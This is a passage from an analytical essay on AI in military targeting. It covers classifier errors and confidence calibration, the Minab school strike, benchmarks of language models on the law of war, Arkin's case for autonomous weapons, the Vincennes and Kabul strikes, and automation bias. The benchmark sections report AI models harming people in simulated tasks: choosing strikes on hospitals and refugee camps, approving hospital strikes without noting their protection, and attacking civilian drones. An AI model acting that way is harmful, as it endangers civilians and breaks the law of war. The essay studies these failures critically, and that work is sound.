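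Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also simulated an army that has images of most vehicles from the angle it needs but lacks them for a few. At the largest gap, the network recognised those few only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when it had no images of any vehicle from that angle. It misidentified most of them as vehicles it did have images of from that angle. Adding images of only some vehicles from a new angle can therefore make the network worse at recognising the rest.

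An army's own data may be better than a public set of civilian vehicles, but images of an enemy's newest missile launchers are hard to get, and enemies hide the launchers. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, Air Force Times, 2026) cites Pentagon figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives against targets in the open.

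The Maven figures are at least two years old, and such systems can improve quickly. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that in Maven's first field trial that year, its software identified about 60 percent of objects correctly after a few days and about 80 percent after just over a week of updates. Such improvement depends on analysts being able to see the mistakes, as they could with people, cars and buildings in a video.

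### Confidence scores

An officer can avoid these errors by acting only on high scores, provided the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of objects with a score of 0.9 are labelled correctly. Softmax does not ensure this, because it only makes the scores add up to 1.

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described an experimental targeting program that failed when it was given data from a different sensor. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. The new sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed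 the training data. This is one official's account of one experimental program, but it describes the most dangerous kind of failure, because users could not tell from the confidence score that the program was unreliable.

Even scores that were well calibrated in testing can be too high if targets are rarer in the field. The commander in the Australian Army's example, described earlier, received a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. Suppose a launcher classifier gave a vehicle the same score, and engineers had calibrated the classifier on images half of which showed launchers. Under those conditions, 0.94 means odds of about 16 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. If only one vehicle in a hundred in the area is a launcher, the odds are 99 to 1 against before the classifier scores a vehicle, and a score of 0.94 raises the probability to only about 14 percent. Engineers can correct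 for this if they know roughly how rare launchers are.

### The school in Minab

A system can also recognise everything in its data correctly and still pick the wrong target if the data lacks a decisive fact. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, over 100 of them children under 12.

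The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, it was separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a program with no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database.

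Accounts differ on how much software was to blame for the Minab school strike. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blamed the target lists that people maintain. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). It adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, while Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the underlying data. But CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the target-development platform contained warnings that officials ignored for "expediency".

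If CNN's sources are right, at least one program did issue a warning. None of these accounts describes a classifier mistaking a school for a barracks. The database listed the site as a naval facility, so software that ranked the entry would have treated it as one. A more accurate classifier would have helped only if someone had given it a recent image and used it to check the entry.

### Language models and the law of war

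An image classifier cannot use information like the analyst's 2019 record, but a language model can. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it to follow instructions. It can read intelligence reports, rules of engagement and a remark about a new school together, and explain how they bear on each other. Livingstone reports that Maven already uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

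Recalling the law is now easier for AI models than applying it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 percent. However, many of the wrong options were plainly wrong, and the questions mostly asked what a rule says. They did not test whether a model could find the relevant facts in a confusing situation.

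In *WARBENCH*, published in March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues came closer to that. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and added legal difficulties such as human shields and military equipment next to protected buildings. Each of nine models had to write a plan of action as the commander of one side. Three language models marked the plans using checklists of legal principles written by experts in military law. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respected. A second score measures how many of the constraints the model mentioned.

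| Model | Constraints respected | Constraints mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent, restricted weapons 11 percent and other breaches 5 percent. The leading models mostly erred in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The two scores rise and fall together, which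 suggests that models usually broke a rule because they failed to identify that it applied. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and brought Claude's to 94.5 percent.

Li and colleagues then deleted part of each scenario or replaced details with conflicting reports. They scored the resulting plans for tactical quality, not legality. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, and to 0.52 at 60 percent. Contradictions lowered it more, to 0.48 when they affected 40 percent of the information. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to choose one report and ignore the other, or to rely on whatever information remained, such as troop numbers.

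The 92 percent figure calls for some caution. It counts constraints rather than plans, so if a scenario contains several constraints, more than 8 percent of the plans may include a breach. The three models used for marking were also among the nine tested. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time, so gaps of a few points near the top of the table may mean little. The checklists also score proportionality as if it had a correct answer, but the survey of academics and officers described earlier gives reason to doubt that experts would agree on one in hard cases.

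### Choosing targets labelled as civilian

WARBENCH mostly tests whether a model notices a constraint, while *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, from October 2025, tests what models choose when the nature of the target is obvious. Its author, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Every country took three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. The strike options were split equally among military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

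Llama struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 percent. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively, out of roughly 250 actions by all six countries. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at about 15 to 17 per run for every model. Some of those could be lawful, but the simulation did not give enough detail to judge. Expected civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

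Misreading the situation cannot explain a strike on a target labelled "civilian hospital". GPT-4o scored 95.4 percent on the rules in *ARMOR 2025*, yet chose civilian targets in about a third of these runs. Evidently, a model can know a rule and still break it when running a country at war.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The casualty figures are averages from a few past attacks on similar places. All three models are now old.

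### What better models have changed

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test of context. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, read the kind of documents that a military staff might receive at the start of a crisis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional cases with ten to twelve documents each, including some unconfirmed reports and figures that did not match. The models had to set out the problem for a commander in up to 3,000 words, and another model marked the results against 1,257 requirements.

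The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points that a single document stated outright, 49 percent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 percent for judgements that no document stated. Most failures were omissions. In one case, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing secondary plans for regime change. A good staff would see that it must keep the two apart, because mixing them would seem to confirm opponents' claim that the rescue is a pretext for invasion.

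Models also made mistakes that the planners had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the section on known facts, they made these mistakes at 44 percent of the opportunities, but that figure is shaky because the automated marker agreed poorly with the human planners. In a sample of 22 verdicts on the gravest kind of mistake, the marker found the mistake in 45 percent, while a majority of the planners found it in only 9 percent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to confusing items that count a mistake as a "pass", and they corrected 13 items before the main test.

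Machines can now take context into account. The best models can read a file, notice most of the legal constraints in it and explain them, and newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 on *MA-Bench* by 0.115, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The argument against autonomous weapons is therefore getting weaker where it assumes that software will never understand that a building is a school.

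Better models still need somebody to supply the facts. A language model with access only to the target database would have had no more information about the school in Minab than the staff did. With access to the 2019 record or a current map, it might well have caught the error. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want to automate such checks. It is harder to recognise that something is missing when no document mentions it, and current models do worst on the judgements that *MA-Bench* leaves unstated.

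The strongest models also need large computers, and a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries. The small models in WARBENCH took 17 to 31 seconds per decision on a powerful laptop. Compressing the weakest one to save memory cut its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (2025) points out that aerial images are also hard to interpret because they often show many objects of very different sizes against a cluttered background.

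Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, had three fairly small models direct drones defending an area in a simulation. The models almost never sent a drone after a bird, but they often attacked harmless civilian drones that looked like the enemy's. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. Each model had a clear still picture of every object, so real conditions would probably be harder.

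None of these tests shows that people would do better. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* and *MA-Bench* have no human baseline, and WARBENCH gives scores only for models. A staff officer given the same contradictory documents and few minutes would also leave things out.

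## Human error and bias in decisions to kill, and the case for machines

People misread working instruments, see what they expect to see, and sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge. Anyone who compares a weapon's software with human judgement has to count these failures too. Some engineers think the human record is so poor that machines could improve on it, and they defend autonomous weapons as a way of saving civilians.

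### Arkin's argument

The best-known version of the case for machines comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article based on his book of the previous year, Arkin claims that robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do in the same circumstances, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He acknowledges in a later essay that the U.S. Army Research Office supported his work.

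His first reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may have two seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a family. Waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait because an army can replace it. This advantage holds even if the robot is no better than the soldier at recognising bombs.

The advantage of being able to wait before firing does not depend on the robot making the decision, because the pilot of a remotely operated drone is also in no danger and can wait too. Arkin has an answer to this, since he worries that distance lets operators forget that they are killing people. But the safety and the detachment both come from removing the person from the battlefield, and neither shows that software should choose the target. Commanders may also be reluctant to sacrifice a robot that is expensive or is guarding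 their troops.

Arkin also argues that robots feel no anger or panic, can carry sensors that people lack, and can combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. They need not share the human tendency to bend new information to fit existing beliefs. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and he thinks its presence alone might prevent some.

Arkin draws on historical work for the reasons soldiers commit atrocities, such as revenge for dead friends, poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. He also lists reasons civilians die in war, including genocide, the punishment of a population and strategic usefulness. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. This is true of revenge, but genocide and collective punishment are usually policies that leaders order. A robot that feels no hatred could still carry out such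 a policy efficiently unless its makers had built it to refuse.

Arkin wants to build robots that can refuse orders. He acknowledges that engineers would have to turn the law into rules that software can apply, enable the robot to distinguish fighters from civilians reliably, keep its behaviour within those rules, and settle who is responsible for its actions. In 2010 he thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

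### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main modern evidence is an Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, according to an Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). It was the first survey in the series to ask about ethics.

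The results Arkin reproduces match those in the Army's release and those that Human Rights First, the Sun Journal and Time published.

| Question | Arkin's figure | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Had mistreated non-combatants or needlessly damaged property | About 10% of both groups | About 10% of both groups |
| Non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% of soldiers, 38% of Marines | The same |
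| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% of both groups | The same |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade | "Well over a third" | 41% of soldiers, 44% of Marines |
| Torture is acceptable to get important information | "Well over a third" | 36% of soldiers, 39% of Marines |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree | 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would |

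The 10 percent covers hitting or kicking a civilian and breaking property without need, not decisions about whom to attack, and the survey gives no rate of unlawful killing. "Did not agree" may also include people who were unsure. Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* that officials had chosen the units most exposed to combat, so the results probably overstate misconduct among American troops in Iraq as a whole, though they may fairly represent the troops who were doing most of the fighting.

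The survey supports Arkin's argument about emotion. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. This correlation doesn't prove that anger led to the mistreatment, because guilt or a brutal tour could have caused both, but anger probably played some part.

People can also improve. After the survey, the Army added battlefield ethics to its training for junior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. A comparison with machines that do not exist yet should allow for better-trained soldiers.

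### USS Vincennes

Arkin cites one disaster that can be explained without hatred. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the crew's button presses and the data available on their consoles, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with the system's data, second by second. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) sets out the findings.

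The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas during the fight, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ship on its normal route to Dubai.

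An operator first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing instructions. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, then used a device that triggers an aircraft's transponder to send a code. When it showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, he announced an F-14. The code almost certainly came from another aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, and for nearly 90 seconds his device stayed aimed at the area around the airport while the airliner flew away, so it could have picked up a military plane on the ground.

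From then on, contrary evidence had little effect. A second operator repeated the query and got only a civilian code, which was also the only code the main computer ever recorded. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. By then somebody had tagged the track "F-14" on the large shared screen, which could not show altitude.

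The crew's beliefs differed most clearly from the data on the airliner's altitude. The plane climbed throughout its flight, but several crew members reported or later remembered a dive.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computer | What a crew member reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
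| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may have formed afterwards. Investigators found that the plane passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. One sailor said he had not been able to get that figure out of his mind. But at least one operator was calling out a falling altitude before the captain fired, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His console would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit the story he already believes. The investigators also thought he might simply have confused the range, which was falling, with the altitude.

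The captain's adviser on air defence passed the warning on without looking at the display in front of him. He said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but held off because the plane was emitting no radar signals. He fired at about 10 miles, less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged the plane no threat. He noted its altitude, its lack of radar emissions and a course that would not bring it close to his ship. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The comparison is useful but uneven, because the plane was flying towards the Vincennes and the Sides was not in a gun battle.

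Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a dive "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was closing on his ship and ignored every warning. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Crowe was not a detached reviewer, since he had given the public the first account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his claims from that account, including that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

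The investigators wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computer, he might not have fired. This is some of the strongest historical evidence for Arkin's view. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and was not designed to. A fully automatic system would have had the correct altitude and civilian code, along with everything on Crowe's list. Its decision would then have depended on how its designers had told it to treat an unidentified aircraft that did not answer, and the crew already had standing instructions to assume that such an aircraft was an enemy.

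### The Kabul strike

The Vincennes crew had seven minutes to decide, but a US drone team in Kabul misidentified a man even after watching him for eight hours on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the Americans expected a second attack.

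General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said afterwards that intelligence had indicated ISIS-K was preparing "a specific-type vehicle at a specific-type location", Good Morning America reported. Analysts connected this intelligence to a particular house and car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. According to Janes, he told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself, and that the mistake was probably in matching it to that house and car. Once the analysts had made the match, an ordinary working day looked to them like preparation for an attack. The drone fired a Hellfire missile that killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

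The expectation persisted after the strike, which Milley called "righteous". He reasoned that further explosions after the missile hit showed there had been a bomb in the car. The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, at a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021). The Intercept (2021) reported that Said, in his review, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" and found no violation of the law of war.

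Confirmation bias means reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. In a hypothetical case, the chance that a car belongs to a bomber is 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. Watchers then see the driver do five things, such as loading containers or stopping at an office, that an aid worker would do just as often as a bomber, so the odds should not change. If the watchers treat each action as only twice as likely from a bomber, they double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or a 78 percent chance. Watching for longer would make them more certain.

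Said's recommendations were procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises such fixes as too modest. A drone strike is a long analytical operation, so its errors are harder to excuse as made in the heat of the moment than a gunner's split-second mistake at a checkpoint.

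That also limits what Arkin's robots could have done in Kabul. The drone's operators were in no danger from the car, so fear for their own lives was not the problem. Software could have correctly given each ambiguous action no weight as evidence. But if analysts had given it that house and car as the target profile, it would have found a perfect match.

### Race and the decision to shoot

Two disasters cannot show how often expectation distorts a decision to kill, or by how much, but psychologists have measured the effect of one kind of expectation in the laboratory. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll and colleagues, 2002) describes a simple video game in which Black and white men appeared against everyday backgrounds, each holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. Players had to press "shoot" for armed men and "don't shoot" for the rest, within 850 milliseconds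 in the first experiment.

White players shot armed men faster when the men were Black, and decided not to shoot unarmed men faster when the men were white. When the researchers cut the time limit, players mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, and more often failed to shoot armed men who were white than armed men who were Black. The size of the bias did not depend on how prejudiced a player was, but it did vary with how strongly players thought the culture stereotyped Black people as dangerous. Black and white players in a community sample showed about the same bias.

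Later work suggests the effect is real but small. In *Is the evidence from racial bias shooting task studies a smoking gun?*, Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies and measured differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a set of results.

| Measure | Size of difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faster to shoot armed Black targets | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
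| Slower to clear unarmed Black targets | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Lower threshold for shooting Black targets | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |

A difference of 0.13 is hard to notice in any one person. A randomly chosen player's average time for armed Black men will be shorter than another player's for armed white men about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if race made no difference. The threshold is the amount of evidence a player needs before shooting, much like the score above which a classifier reports a target. The threshold result matters most for targeting but is also the least certain, because its interval nearly reaches zero.

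Trained people's results differ from the students'. In a 2007 study, Correll and colleagues found that police officers showed the bias in their reaction times, but much less of it than members of the public in their decisions whether to shoot. In *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), Lois James, Stephen James and Bryan Vila tested officers in a more realistic simulator and found that they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake than unarmed white ones. The officers may have feared the consequences of shooting a Black suspect, or known what the researchers were looking for.

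None of this research studied soldiers choosing targets in a war, and an analyst watching a thermal image taken from 5,000 metres may not see anyone's skin colour. But the analyst can still see a neighbourhood, a style of dress or a group of men without women, and could come to associate any of these with danger. The experiments make this plausible but don't show how large the effect would be.

### How human bias gets into a machine

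Arkin's robots would have no stereotypes of their own, but they could acquire bias from their training data. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) trace bias in these systems to society, to the data and design, and to how people use the finished product. Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how assumptions about men and women get into military systems. An obvious route is a target profile that counts being a man of fighting age as a sign of being a fighter.

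A program can also learn bias from the labels in its training data. For example, an army might monitor two districts, each with 1,000 men and 20 fighters. It distrusts the northern district and watches it more closely, so its analysts have identified 16 of the fighters there but only 8 in the south. They label everyone else a civilian and train a program on the result. The program will treat living in the north as evidence of being a fighter, although fighters are equally common in both districts. If the army then sends its patrols wherever the program finds suspects, it will find more northern fighters, and the next version will look even more accurate. The bias can persist in this way even if no one dislikes northerners after the army first decides to watch them more closely.

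A shortage of data does similar damage. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. None misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Those programs are old and were not weapons, but the mechanism would be the same for any group that rarely appears in a military's images. An army may have the fewest images of the people it meets in its next war.

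Bias is easier to test for in machines than in people. An engineer can change one feature of a program's input, such as the district, and rerun the program a million times, which nobody can do with a human officer. A bias that would take psychologists years to establish in people might take an afternoon to find in software, and engineers could then try to remove it. But they first have to think of testing for it, and they need labels free of the original prejudice. Outsiders can rarely check the tests or the labels, because armies keep their data secret.

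### One mistake across a whole force

Suppose that officers and a program each make the wrong decision 5 percent of the time. If 100 officers each make one decision a day and err independently, an army can expect about five wrong decisions a day, and almost never more than fifteen. If 100 drones run the same program, and it fails only in a certain kind of fog that comes one day in twenty, the daily average is also five, but all 100 drones attack the wrong target whenever that fog comes.

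The second pattern is more dangerous, because people have less chance to notice the problem while it is still small. It also makes buying software a large-scale moral decision, since an army that installs one model everywhere makes the same choice for every unit. In the simulated crises described earlier, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* found that Llama 3.1 averaged nearly four times as many civilian strikes per simulation as Gemini 2.5. Its author concludes that choosing a model means choosing an acceptable level of legal and moral risk.

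Human errors are not fully independent either. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report that the plane was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion on their own. Rules, training and rumours also spread mistakes through an army. A shared program has one advantage over shared habits, because engineers who find the fault can correct every copy.

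### Refusal and mercy

Arkin's account of human failure leaves out the times when people behave better than their orders require. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they continued killing. In the case described earlier, the Rangers let the girl with the goats go, even though attacking her may have been lawful.

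Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 percent of a sample of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in an engagement, though 80 percent had the chance. He also cites a study in which half of the F-86 pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Arkin presents these figures as signs of how hard it is to make people into fighters, but one could equally read them as evidence that many people resist killing. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall ever collected the data for his figure, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

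Mercy is unreliable. Thompson had to intervene because many other Americans at My Lai were murdering civilians, and in the 2006 survey only 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade who killed an innocent person. A robot that always refused unlawful orders would be far better. But the government that owns the robot also controls its software, and a government planning a massacre could remove the refusal, which would be harder to do with thousands of soldiers. Human reluctance therefore matters most in the worst cases, which an average error rate hides.

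### What a fair comparison would measure

Arkin's claim is empirical, so in principle somebody could test it. The test would give people and machines the same decisions, information and time. It would also need a third group of people working with the machine's advice, since most armies use such software this way, and the combination can do worse than either alone when people defer to the machine. Independent judges would have to know what each target really was.

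A fair test would count every wrongful attack and the number of people it killed, not only violations of the law. Official reviews found no culpable conduct in the Vincennes case and no violation of the law of war in the Kabul case, so a count of violations would leave out the 300 civilians who died in those attacks.

A test comparing soldiers with machines would also have to count the lawful targets that each missed. A machine that never fires makes no wrongful attacks but is useless as a weapon. Suppose soldiers hit 80 of 100 lawful targets and wrongly attack 4 of 100 civilian ones, while a machine hits 30 and wrongly attacks 1. The machine may be better at telling lawful targets from civilian ones, or it may just have a stricter threshold for firing. To find out, testers could lower the threshold until the machine also hits 80 lawful targets, then count its wrongful attacks again.

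Comparisons of human and machine decisions must include ordinary cases. Investigators study disasters, so nobody has comparable records of the times a crew checked again and held its fire. Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If people wrongly attacked 1 percent of civilian targets and a machine 0.5 percent, testers would need about 4,700 such decisions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need far more to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe in which every copy of a program fails at once.

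Some features of combat are hard to reproduce in any test. People in a simulator are not afraid of dying, so a test leaves out the weakness that Arkin's first reason depends on. Enemies adapt to a machine once they have met it. Proportionality also has no agreed answer to mark against, as the survey of academics and officers suggested. And a lower error rate per attack does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a machine halved the share of attacks that were wrongful but made attacking so easy that an army attacked three times as often, civilians would suffer 50 percent more wrongful attacks.

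No published study appears to meet these conditions. The Pentagon's 2024 accuracy figures for Maven compare software with human analysts, but only at recognising objects, not at deciding whether to attack them. The case of the Vincennes and the Sides is closer to a controlled comparison than most of the literature, but both ships had human captains.

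## How human review weakens when a machine proposes the target

Most armies that use targeting software have a person approve each strike, and they count on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. But the reviewer may decide very little, because they defer to the machine or have too many cases to check in the time available. Software may also have already filtered the evidence they see, so even a careful reviewer misses what it left out.

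### Giving up a correct answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People commit an error of commission when they act on the machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because it gave no alert. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on decisions to kill, which test errors of commission.

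Participants flew a simulated drone over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol. A robot partner agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree half the time, regardless of the right answer. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

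| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In Experiment 1, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In Experiment 2, making the robot more human-like had only a small effect.

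Someone who ignored the robot in Experiment 1 would have stayed at about 72 percent, and someone who always gave in would have fallen to 28. A person who reversed 58.3 percent of their answers blindly would have kept 41.7 percent of the correct ones and fixed 58.3 percent of the wrong ones, which gives

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 0.46.

The students scored 54 percent, so they could still sometimes tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones.

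Experiment 2 is harder to interpret. If people had reversed their answers without regard to whether they were right, accuracy would have been about 45 percent, higher than the actual 41.3 percent. But in the paper's statistical model, people were less likely to reverse a first answer that was right. Both results could be true if first answers were much more accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. So only Experiment 1 clearly supports the claim that people could still partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

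Doubt seems to have driven much of the deference. In Experiment 1, people who changed their answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, but its agreement still raised people's confidence by about 16 points. In Experiment 2, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though they had no evidence of how well it had done. They were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", so bad advice to attack may sway people less than bad advice to hold fire.

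In a hypothetical case, a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer working alone would spot 80 of those errors. If deference leads the reviewer to drop 53 percent of these correct objections when the program repeats its proposal, the reviewer approves about 62 wrong targets instead of 20.

That rate may not carry over to real targeting. None of the participants was chosen for military experience, and the students were mostly women of about 21. Once the symbol disappeared, participants had nothing left to check, whereas an analyst can usually replay a video. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not try to model real targeting procedures. They also did not include a human partner for comparison, so their results can't show that people defer to a machine more than to a colleague.

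### When people can check for themselves

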